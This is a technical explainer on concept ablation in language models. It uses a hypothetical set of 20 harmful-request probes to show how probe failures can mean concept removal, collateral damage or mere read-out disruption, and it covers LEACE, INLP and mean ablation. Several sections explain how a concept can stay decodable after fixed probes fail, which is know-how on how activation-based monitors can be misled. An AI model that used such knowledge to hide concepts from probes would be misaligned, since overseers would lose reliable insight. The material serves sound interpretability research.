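# Interpreting probe failures after concept ablation: collateral damage or concept removal

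## Probes, deleted directions and the ways a collapse can be read

In concept ablation, a researcher finds the part of a language model's internal activity that seems to carry a concept, deletes it while the model runs, and looks at what changes. One common way to check for changes is with a probe, a simple classifier that identifies a property from the model's internal activity. Researchers use ablation to learn whether a model depends on a concept, and sometimes to remove an unwanted concept. Both uses require knowing what the deletion removed, and failing probes are ambiguous evidence of that.

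In a hypothetical case, a team trains 20 probes on a language model, each to detect a different kind of harmful request, such as requests about weapons, employment scams or data theft. Each probe is about 90% accurate. After the team deletes a single direction from the model's activations, 18 of the same 20 probes do no better than chance. The model may no longer represent harmfulness, but it's also possible that the deletion damaged other things the probes relied on, or that the information about harmfulness is still there in a form the old probes cannot read.

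### Activations, directions and probes

A language model converts each token of its input, a word or a piece of one, into a long list of numbers, which its layers then update one after another. The list at a given layer is the activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares 29 models whose activations have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions.

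A direction is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to carry a concept, which is more strongly present the further an activation extends along the vector. The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version, such as language models representing the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only relative to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a set of test data. They illustrate this with a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello,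 where probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy at telling white stones from black ones, but 99 per cent at telling "my" stones from "yours" on the same boards.

A model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks do this by giving concepts directions that overlap because they are not at right angles. Deleting one direction also removes part of any direction that overlaps with it.

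*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the most productive years of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations held syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Researchers feed the model statements whose truth is known, record the activation at the final token of each, and subtract the average so that the data centre on zero. They then fit a logistic regression, which learns one weight per dimension, on 70 per cent of the statements and test it on the other 30 per cent.

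The learned weights form a vector w, and the probe's score for an activation h is the dot product w·h. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this score, which is computed for one prompt, from the probe's accuracy, which is computed over a whole test set. If an ablation lowers every score by the same amount, accuracy at the old threshold may collapse even though the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve depends only on the ranking. It is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, and it is 0.5 at chance. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports this area as an average over five rounds, with each fifth of the data used once as the test set.

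### What the deletion does

Directional ablation subtracts from each activation its component along the chosen direction. With h for the activation and d for the direction, the formula is

h' = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d, and the formula subtracts that component. For the two-entry activation h = (2, 1) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along d, and the part at right angles to d is unchanged. A probe with weights exactly along d now gives every input the same score. A probe along the first axis, which partly overlaps with d, gave this activation a score of 2 before the deletion and gives it 0.8 afterward. How much such probes lose depends on the angle between their weights and d.

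Researchers train a fixed probe before the ablation and apply it unchanged afterward. They train a refitted probe from scratch on the ablated activations. In the 20-probe case, all 18 probes that failed are fixed probes.

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for an ablated component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, and takes the midpoint between their two activations as the point where no signal about truth remains. Zero can fall on either side of that midpoint, so setting a component to zero removes only part of the signal on one prompt and overshoots on another. This does not affect a probe at the same layer, because every activation ends up with the same value along d. It may affect later layers, because they were trained on the usual range of values.

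The location of the deletion also matters, because later layers can rebuild what an ablation at one layer removes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) documents this in Ouro, a model that sends its activations through the same layers several times. Deleting one concept's direction in the second loop alone changed none of 42 answers, because the later loops derived the content again. Deleting ten directions at the same point left only 6 of the 42 answers unchanged.

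A concept's direction can change between layers, so an ablation that deletes the same direction at every layer may miss the concept at several of them. Henry tracked each concept's direction across the layers where the concept takes shape, in 493 concept-model pairs. The mean cosine between the starting and ending directions was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. Ablating at more sites doesn't always remove more of the concept either. In two of the three models where Henry tried it, ablating at all the chosen sites together suppressed the concept less than ablating at the best single site, possibly because the early deletions shifted later activations away from the directions estimated for them. In the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, ablating at more sites usually suppressed the concept more. The team in the 20-probe case therefore needs to state both where it deleted the direction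 and where its probes read, because probes several layers downstream test the deletion together with anything later layers have restored.

All of this concerns deletion at run time, which is reversible and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zeroing weights is permanent and may not do the same damage. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct colours, and during training tied red to the first of four internal dimensions. Projecting red out at run time raised the reconstruction error for red by 0.28 and left cyan, the opposite colour, unharmed. Zeroing the weights of that dimension raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. They explain that other concepts had leaked into the dimension and were deleted with it. In a second design, which kept everything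 except red out of the dimension, cyan survived the zeroing too. The comparison is imperfect because the network rescales its activations after the weight deletion but not after the run-time one, and because the figures come from models that Fraser and Wielopolski picked for their selectivity out of 60 training runs per design. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a result for one kind of deletion holds for the other.

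### Four readings of one collapse

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) evaluates interventions like the team's on completeness, or how fully they remove the target concept, and selectivity, or how little they change everything else. Earlier critics had doubted both, because the deleted information might be recoverable and much of the effect might come from damage to correlated properties. These doubts lead to four possible readings of the results from the 20 probes.

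Concept removal means that a stated class of probes can no longer detect harmfulness from the activations. The class has to be stated because a nonlinear probe may detect a concept that no linear probe can.

Collateral damage is the loss of information or ability other than the target concept, and it can be narrow or broad. In the narrow form, the deletion damages particular concepts related to the target. Perhaps the 18 probes had relied on rudeness or talk of violence, and the deletion damaged those. In the broad form, the deletion disturbs the model's activations so much that nearly everything suffers. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports both forms in an image generator, although it pushed activations towards "cat" and deleted nothing. On 40 prompts for trucks, the cat direction and a random direction of equal strength damaged the truck equally. On 40 prompts for dogs,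 the cat direction removed the dog and painted a cat, while the random direction did neither.

Read-out disruption occurs when a fixed probe fails but a refitted probe can still read the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives an example in which the activation contains a yes-or-no fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry without loss. Whether the model's behaviour suffers depends on which entry its later layers use.

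The readings predict different results for three further measurements: refitted probes for the concept, an off-target panel (probes and behavioural tests for concepts the ablation should leave intact), and the model's behaviour on tasks that involve the concept.

| Reading | Refitted probes for the concept | Off-target panel | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept removal | Stay at chance | Holds | Tasks that need the concept fail |
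| Damage to particular other concepts | Recover, unless the concept went too | A few related concepts fall, the rest hold | Tasks that need the damaged concepts fail |
| General breakage | Recover poorly | Falls across the board | Most tasks fail, related or not |
| Read-out disruption | Recover | Holds | May hold or fail, depending on what later layers read |

Removal and damage can occur together. An ablation may remove harmfulness along with much of what the model represents about violence in history books. The refitted probes then stay at chance, and some scores on the off-target panel also fall. Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method they tested on BERT, an older language model, so a mixed result would not be surprising. The team therefore needs to determine both whether the target concept was removed and whether anything else was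 damaged.

A high completeness score does not always rule out read-out disruption. For a yes-or-no concept, Canby and colleagues compute completeness as 1 − 2δ, where δ is the distance between the probe's probabilities and an even split, so a probe left at 50–50 gives 1 and one that is still certain gives 0. They train these probes on separate data, which guards against some errors, but they use activations from before the intervention and keep the probes fixed afterwards. A concept that had only moved to where the probes can't detect it could therefore score as high as one that was gone.

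The behaviour column provides the weakest evidence of the three. Palit and colleagues deleted features that fed a toxicity probe in the model Gemma-2-2B. The mean probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next word the model produced did not change on any prompt. Probe score and output were less separate for truthfulness, where a quarter of the next words changed. Later components can also compensate when a researcher ablates earlier ones, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues trace much of it to components that already opposed the model's verdict before the ablation and weaken once the signal they oppose is gone. Of 81 candidate components downstream of the deletion, 52 behaved this way. Unchanged behaviour can therefore understate what an ablation removed.

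### Why the number of failed probes does not decide

All four readings predict that fixed probes will fail. Eighteen failures out of 20 is about as many as the team should expect whichever reading is true, so the result is little evidence for one reading over another.

Eighteen failed probes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all 20 probes may be measuring the same thing. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the hypothetical experiment in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 probes for 55 kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stacked the weight vectors into a matrix, and computed how many dimensions account for 95 per cent of their total squared length. One dimension was enough in every layer except the second-to-last. The probes therefore had nearly the same weights, and such probes fail together when their shared direction is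 removed.

Some of this agreement may come from the training data. Shah and colleagues used only ten harmful prompts per kind and drew their safe prompts from a single general collection of instructions, so any probe could score well by detecting whatever distinguishes that collection. The probes' trigger words also suggest this. "Talal", "Halifax" and "the" were among the strongest triggers for the weapons probe at one layer and for the data-theft probe at another. In the 20-probe case, the two probes that still worked are as open to doubt as the 18 that failed. They may read harmfulness from a second place in the activations, or they may never have read it and instead respond to, say, the vocabulary of taxation.

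A matched random control tests whether any deletion would have had this effect. It applies the same ablation to random directions, matching the number of directions deleted and, where possible, the variance removed. The control is needed because, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) argues for a vision model, a finding about a representation is informative only when compared with a baseline that lacks the property in question.

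Deleting the same number of random directions is a weak control. In Henry's data, deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between sentences with and without the concept by 66.3 per cent on average, while deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07 per cent. But in a space of n dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only 1/n with any given direction, so the 0.07 per cent mostly reflects the width of the models, and Henry declines to treat the ratio as an effect size. Jiang also used random directions whose variance was within 20 per cent of the probe direction's. Deleting these reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 0.4 per cent, which is better evidence that the harm was specific to the probe direction. If the 20 probes still work after the team's random deletions, the team can set aside the idea that any deletion of that size would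 have made them fail. It still cannot tell whether the concept was removed or its read-out was disrupted, since deleting that particular direction could do either.

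## What geometry predicts when one direction is deleted

The team could have predicted much of what happened to its 20 probes from the angles between the probes' weights, the deleted direction and the directions that carry other concepts. This calculation gives the losses to expect from the deletion alone, so any larger loss needs another explanation.

### Why fixed probes fail together

Substituting the ablated activation h' = h − (h·d)d into a probe's score w·h gives

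w·h' = w·h − (w·d)(h·d)

The deletion therefore changes the score by −(w·d)(h·d). The factor w·d depends only on the probe and h·d only on the prompt, so on a given prompt, each probe's score changes in proportion to its w·d. For weights of length 1, w·d is the cosine of the angle between the probe and the deleted direction.

The effect on accuracy depends on where the probes' signal came from. Suppose activations average +2 along d for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and everything else is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe of length 1 whose cosine with d is c then has an average score of 2c on harmful prompts and −2c on harmless ones. With a threshold of zero, its accuracy is Φ(2c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

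| Cosine of probe with d | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 50% |

All three probes end at chance because the two kinds of prompt differed only along d. How far each one fell depends on its accuracy before the deletion, not on how much the deletion removed, which was the same in all three cases.

Shah and colleagues found near-identical weights among their 55 probes. Such similarity is sufficient for probes to fail together, but not necessary. In this example, a probe with 90 per cent accuracy has a cosine of 0.64 with d, an angle of about 50 degrees. Two such probes can lie on opposite sides of d, about 100 degrees apart, and both will fall to chance when d is deleted.

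If all of the signal lay along d, no fixed probe could beat chance after the deletion. The two surviving probes still do, so they must be using some signal from outside d, although we can't tell from the algebra whether that signal is harmfulness.

### Damage to a second concept

Suppose the team wants to keep another concept, such as whether a text describes violence. Its signal is also ±2, along a direction e whose cosine with d is c. If the team holds harmfulness constant, for instance by testing only on harmless prompts, a probe along e has an accuracy of Φ(2), or 98 per cent, before d is deleted.

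Deleting d removes the part of e along d and leaves the perpendicular part, which has length √(1 − c²). The signal shrinks from ±2 to ±2√(1 − c²), while the noise in the remaining dimensions stays the same. The best possible accuracy is now Φ(2√(1 − c²)).

| Cosine of second concept with d | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 73% |

After the deletion, the fixed probe along e does exactly as well as the best possible probe. If c is the cosine between e and the deleted direction, the probe's signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − c² and its noise by a factor of √(1 − c²), so its signal-to-noise ratio shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c²). Refitting can't recover this loss, because the deletion has destroyed part of the signal.

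Collateral damage is therefore slight when the two directions overlap moderately, and it grows steeply as they approach each other. The formula also explains why Henry found negligible loss after deleting random directions. In small colour models, Fraser and Wielopolski found that the error after deleting red likewise grew with a colour's similarity to red. Before the ablation, the team could measure the cosine between harmfulness and each concept on its off-target panel and write down the accuracy it expects for each. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a serious prediction would also need their measured covariance.

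Deletion can raise the violence probe's accuracy when harmfulness varies too. At a cosine of 0.6, the harmfulness of each prompt adds 1.2 to the probe's score or subtracts 1.2 from it. If the two concepts vary independently, a probe along e has an accuracy of 89 per cent before the deletion. Deletion removes this interference and accuracy rises to 95 per cent, even though part of the violence signal is also lost. An improved score on the off-target panel therefore doesn't prove that the deletion spared the concept.

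Removing one concept can also affect others that are correlated with it in the data. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of removing gender from a system that screens CVs. Certain professions are strongly associated with gender, so this may make profession harder to predict. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces least-squares concept erasure, tested this on short biographies processed by BERT. Removing gender lowered accuracy at predicting profession from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. A measure of how differently the classifier treated men and women fell by more than half, from 0.198 to 0.084. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from the classifier using gender as a shortcut, and it's debatable whether losing a shortcut counts as damage.

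### When no linear probe can help

In the first example, deleting d removed the concept completely because the two classes differed only in their means. *LEACE* proves a general version of this result without assuming normally distributed noise. The theorem covers linear predictors, which multiply the activation by weights and add a constant, and losses that are convex in the prediction, such as squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression. No linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any such loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. An equivalent condition is that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the class label.

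If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Suppose we replace each activation with the mean of its class. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so this replacement cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. But because the means are equal, the predictor now gives the same output for every example, so its loss on the original activations was no better than that of a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, moving the weights slightly from zero in the direction of that difference lowers the log loss.

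For a yes-or-no concept, the theorem identifies the direction to delete as the difference between the two class means. EleutherAI's *diff in means* states that neutralising this direction is necessary and sufficient for erasing the linearly available information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already proposed this deletion, under the name Mean Projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. In their tests on word embeddings, one projection stopped linear classifiers from detecting gender, while an earlier method needed 10 to 15.

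Erasing a concept with more than two classes generally requires deleting more than one direction. Three class means usually span a plane, so equalising them requires deleting two directions. *LEACE* deleted 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. If the team had tried to make its 20 kinds of harmful request indistinguishable from each other, deleting one direction would almost certainly not have been enough.

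### Deleting a probe's weights is a different operation

Researchers often delete the weight vector of a trained probe instead of the mean difference. The two vectors differ because a probe's weights also cancel noise. When Jiang deleted the weight vector, the concept remained.

A four-point dataset from *LEACE* shows that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between class means. Each activation has two entries, and the label is +1 or −1. The first entry is also +1 or −1, chosen at random independently of the label, and the second is the sum of the first entry and the label. The activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, while (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. A probe with weights (−1, 1) subtracts the first entry from the second and recovers the label perfectly. But the class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the mean difference lies along the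 second axis, 45 degrees away from the probe's weights.

The two possible deletions have these effects:

| Direction deleted | Activations with label +1 | Activations with label −1 | Original probe | Best new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Probe's weights | (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5), (−1.5, −1.5) | 50% | 75% |

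Deleting either the mean-difference direction or the probe's weight direction lowers the original probe's accuracy to 50 per cent. Deleting the mean-difference direction removes all information about the label, but deleting the weight direction leaves four distinct points, from which a nonlinear classifier could still recover every label.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from neuroimaging for the distinction. A filter is the direction from which a classifier can most easily read a concept, and a pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Probe weights are a filter. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that in a linear model with structured noise, the noise largely determines the filter's direction. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations converts a filter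 into a pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that for two classes, the pattern is equivalent to the difference of the means.

The gap between a probe's weights and the mean difference is large in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights, pattern and mean difference for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. At those angles, deleting the weight vector would leave at least 95 per cent of the mean difference's length. The weights also varied with the training questions, while the mean difference was stable.

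*Null It Out* (2020) notes that deleting the directions defined by one classifier's weights is not enough, since researchers can often train another classifier on what remains. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, deletes those directions and repeats. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain why this takes so many rounds when the classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. The points at the edges of the classes determine that gap, so the weights may not reflect where most of the points lie. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds on BERT deleted 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Deleting so many dimensions also makes it hard to attribute any change in the model to the target concept.

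*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* compares both deletions for truth in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Its probes come from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like direction without labelled examples. After one probe's direction was deleted, a new probe still reached 91 per cent accuracy, down from 92 per cent. Deleting the mean difference reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, which shows that all of the linearly available information shared one direction. The post also reports 20 probes at right angles to one another that all worked well, but given this result, they are not evidence that the model stores truth in 20 separate places.

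The team therefore needs to say how it obtained the direction it deleted. If it used the weights of one probe, the 18 similar probes could have failed even though the model kept almost all its information about harmfulness.

### What equal means leave open

Nonlinear probes may still detect a concept after a deletion that makes every linear probe fail. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings with a single projection, a nonlinear classifier could still detect it with 81.6 per cent accuracy. In the first worked example, no probe could distinguish the classes after the deletion, because both had normally distributed noise with the same covariance, so equal means made their distributions identical. In real activations, equal means don't guarantee identical distributions.

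Some concepts are not directions. Suppose an activation has two independent standard normal entries, x and y, and the concept is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Neither entry is correlated with the concept, so a linear probe trained with squared error does no better than a constant guess, even before a direction is deleted. A probe that reads one direction and can square the result does better. Reading x, for example, changes the best estimate of the concept from 2 to x² + 1, which accounts for half of the concept's variance.

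If a researcher deletes the x direction and refits this probe, it can use y instead and perform exactly as well as before. But the deletion destroyed the contribution of x², and a probe able to use both entries would go from explaining all of the variance to explaining half. From the unchanged score alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept was stored twice, as in Jiang's duplicated fact, where the score is also unchanged but no information is lost. Full recovery after refitting thus shows that some information survived, but not that all of it did.

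The theorem also leaves out accuracy, because it covers only convex losses and accuracy is not one. Suppose that after a deletion, nine out of ten harmful prompts have a value of +1 along some remaining direction and the tenth has −9, while nine out of ten harmless prompts have −1 and the tenth has +9. Both means are zero, so logistic regression would learn a weight of zero, suggesting that nothing is left. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 90 per cent of the prompts correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out this weakness of means and propose replacing them with Tukey medians, central points that a few outliers can't move far. Tukey medians take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues still recommend means in practice.

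The guarantee also holds only for the distribution on which the class means are equal. On a new set of prompts, the mean difference may point in a different direction. If its cosine with the deleted direction is 0.9 and the separation is again ±2, the formula for damage to a second concept gives a remaining accuracy of 81 per cent for the target itself. A slightly misplaced deletion therefore leaves much of the target decodable, for the same geometric reason that neighbouring concepts survive. Even at a cosine of 0.99, a probe could reach 61 per cent.

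Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn a difference that doesn't appear in the class means into one that does. If harmful prompts have the values +1 and −1 equally often and harmless prompts always have 0, their means are equal, but a layer that computes absolute values would separate them completely. An early deletion also changes later activations, so *LEACE* works through the model in order, estimating and applying the deletion at one layer before using the altered activations to estimate the next.

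### Zero and mean ablation

If the average component along d is nonzero, directional ablation also shifts every activation by a constant. The average score of a fixed probe changes by −(w·d)(μ·d), where μ is the mean activation, but its threshold stays the same.

This shift alone can make a probe fail. If every activation in the earlier violence probe example (cosine 0.6, harmfulness held constant) has an extra 5 along d, all of the probe's scores rise by 3, and training places the threshold at 3. After zero ablation removes the 3, the scores for the two classes centre on +1.28 and −1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Nearly every prompt then falls below the threshold, and accuracy drops from 98 to 51 per cent. However, the prompts keep most of their ranking, and moving the threshold to zero would bring accuracy back to 95 per cent. Overlap with the deleted direction therefore accounts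 for 3 percentage points of the fall, and the misplaced threshold for the other 44.

Mean ablation avoids the shift by setting the component to its average:

h' = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

Under mean ablation, every activation in the example keeps its value of 5 along d, so the old threshold remains correct and the fixed probe scores 95 per cent. A refitted probe does equally well under either form of ablation because it learns its own threshold. If the team's off-target probes fail under zero ablation and recover under mean ablation, the shift caused the failure, not lost information. The comparison is much less informative for the harmfulness probes, because both forms give every prompt the same value along d, and a probe that relied on d alone scores at chance under either.

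Most research on whether to replace activations with zero or with their mean studies the ablation of whole components, such as attention heads, but the reasoning carries over to single directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation to check whether the results depend on this choice. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), reduced models needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

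Mean ablation requires choosing which prompts to average over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method deletes information that varies across those prompts and preserves what is constant. A mean over harmful prompts alone would give every activation a value typical of harmful prompts. An unbalanced mixture causes a milder version of the same problem. If 90 per cent of the prompts are harmless, the mean in the first worked example is −1.6, close to the harmless centre of −2, and later layers may treat every prompt as harmless. A balanced set of prompts avoids this because its mean is midway between the classes.

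Mean ablation isn't always less damaging than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage in image classifiers trained on a standard set of small photographs. This may be because many units in such networks are inactive on most images, which would make zero their most common value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes a third option, in which the researcher optimises the replacement constant instead of fixing it at zero or the mean.

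A researcher can also replace the deleted component with a value that depends on the rest of the activation. In the four-point dataset, deleting the second entry changes an activation (x, y) into (x, 0). Copying the first entry into the second gives (x, x), which contains no more information about the label but stays closer to the original, with a mean squared change of 1 instead of 2. A fixed probe that uses the second entry to predict x fails completely after deletion but works perfectly after copying, while a refitted probe for x works in both cases.

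Holsteg and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections delete the same directions but replace them differently, linear classifiers refitted without regularisation make identical predictions after either one, while the predictions of fixed classifiers typically differ. Their method, SPLICE, chooses the replacement to preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen second label, while still preventing linear classifiers from detecting the target. This can keep existing probes and later layers working, but it can't give a refitted linear probe any information that a cruder deletion would have destroyed.

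The choice of replacement can greatly affect a whole model. *LEACE* erased parts of speech at every layer of seven language models and measured their error in predicting text, in bits per byte. In LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with least-squares erasure and to 3.24 with an older method, which also removes all linear information about the concept but neither restores the mean nor adjusts for correlations between features. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. The older method did more harm in all seven models, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the mean from that of the correlations. A researcher who had used only the older method would have attributed the damage to the loss of parts of speech, when it came largely from how they were erased.

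## Probes trained again after the ablation

In a refit test, a researcher trains a new probe on the ablated activations to check whether the concept is still readable after the old probes fail. This distinguishes concept removal from read-out disruption and requires training only one extra probe.

### Running the test

The team in the 20-probe case would take four steps for each probe:

1. Delete the direction while the model processes a set of labelled prompts.
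2. Record the ablated activations at the layer where the original probe read.
3. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set, and train a new probe on the training set with the original probe's settings.
4. Compare the new probe's accuracy on the test set with the original accuracy and with chance.

The recorded activations must be the ones that the deletion changed. Jiang points out that a layer of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, returns its own output separately from the running total of earlier layers. Someone who records only the running total is reading one layer too early, and a new probe might then appear to recover only because the deletion never reached the recorded activations.

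The split between training and test data should keep all tokens from a prompt on the same side. Tokens from the same prompt have similar activations, so a probe trained on some of them has an unfair advantage when tested on the rest. Accuracy also depends on the training settings. In one of Jiang's fits, too strong a penalty on large weights cut a probe's accuracy from 97.8 to 41.8 per cent without any deletion. A team that refits with a badly chosen penalty could mistake such a drop for removal of the concept.

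Chance can be higher than one divided by the number of possible answers. One of Jiang's tasks has 11 answers, so a uniform random guess is right 9 per cent of the time. A guess based only on position in the text is right 24 per cent of the time, because some answers are more common at certain positions. A refitted probe that scores 24 per cent on this task has therefore recovered nothing.

### A fact stored twice

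In the duplicated-fact example from the introduction, h = (y, y), a new probe can still read the fact from the second entry after the first is deleted. Jiang concludes that, because the fact is still available, neither a large drop in the model's performance nor the lack of one shows whether the model needed the fact.

The outcome depends on which direction the researcher deletes. If y is either +1 or −1, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and deleting the diagonal direction between them leaves (0, 0) for every input, which removes both copies. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would give two exact copies equal weight, so deleting the probe's direction would also remove both. Exact duplication is therefore unlikely to explain why probes recover in trained models, and Jiang offers the example only as an illustration. A more likely reason is the gap between a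 probe's weights and the difference between the class means.

### Refitted probes in small sequence models

Jiang ran the refit test on models trained for three tasks in which the right answer is known at every position. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are swapped and rotated, which gives six possible answers. In the bracket task, it outputs the nesting depth at the current position, from 0 to 10.

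The main experiments used five architectures: a transformer, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each model had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. There were four training runs for each combination of task and architecture, 60 in all.

After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba models on the parity task, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. For the transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting.

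A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, so Jiang also deleted all the directions such a probe uses, known as its row space. The row space has one dimension fewer than the number of classes, which gives five dimensions for the permutation task and ten for the bracket task. New probes still recovered. By the *LEACE* theorem, deleting the same number of dimensions would have defeated every linear probe if they had been the ones spanned by the differences between class means. The recovery therefore reflects the choice of directions more than their number.

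On the bracket task, deleting the single direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though a refitted probe predicted nesting depth as well as before. Jiang reports that single deletions reduced accuracy by between 0 and 4.9 per cent on the other two tasks. However, an appendix gives losses on parity of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, so the size of the accuracy loss is less certain than the recovery of the probes.

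Some single-direction results can't be interpreted. Jiang's probes are trained on standardised activations, in which every dimension has the same variance. Converting their weights back to the original scale gives more weight to dimensions that barely vary, so the activations may hardly vary along the resulting direction. Jiang therefore compares the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random directions, and disregards single-direction results where the ratio is below three. Most probe directions had tens of times more variance than random ones. In a larger pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, though, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the 0.02 per cent loss from deleting that direction doesn't show what the model needs. The variance-matched random directions described in the introduction address the opposite concern, that a deletion does harm only because it removes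 a lot of variance.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If a probe trained after one deletion can still read the concept, a researcher can keep deleting with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP repeatedly trains a new classifier and deletes the directions defined by its weights from the representations. It stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

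The name comes from the nullspace of a classifier's weights, the set of activations that those weights score as zero. *Null It Out* proves that each new classifier's weights are at right angles to those of all the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that one round of ablation with a support vector machine guarantees only that no linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. This guarantee holds even if the best linear classifier gets only one example wrong.

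Researchers use different stopping rules. For word embeddings, *Null It Out* ran a fixed 35 rounds, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) continued until a new probe explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in problem difficulty. Jiang stopped when a new probe performed at chance, or after removing at most 100 directions for the small models and 256 for the pretrained ones.

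Learning the directions from data helps. After *Null It Out* deleted ten learned directions, a linear classifier could still detect gender with 54.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.7 per cent when the ten deleted directions were chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she".

Deleting many dimensions can damage information other than the target concept. On short biographies processed by BERT, 300 rounds of deletion aimed at gender reduced accuracy at predicting profession from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. *LEACE* lost only two points in a similar test. But when *Null It Out* ran 100 rounds on simple word counts, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent.

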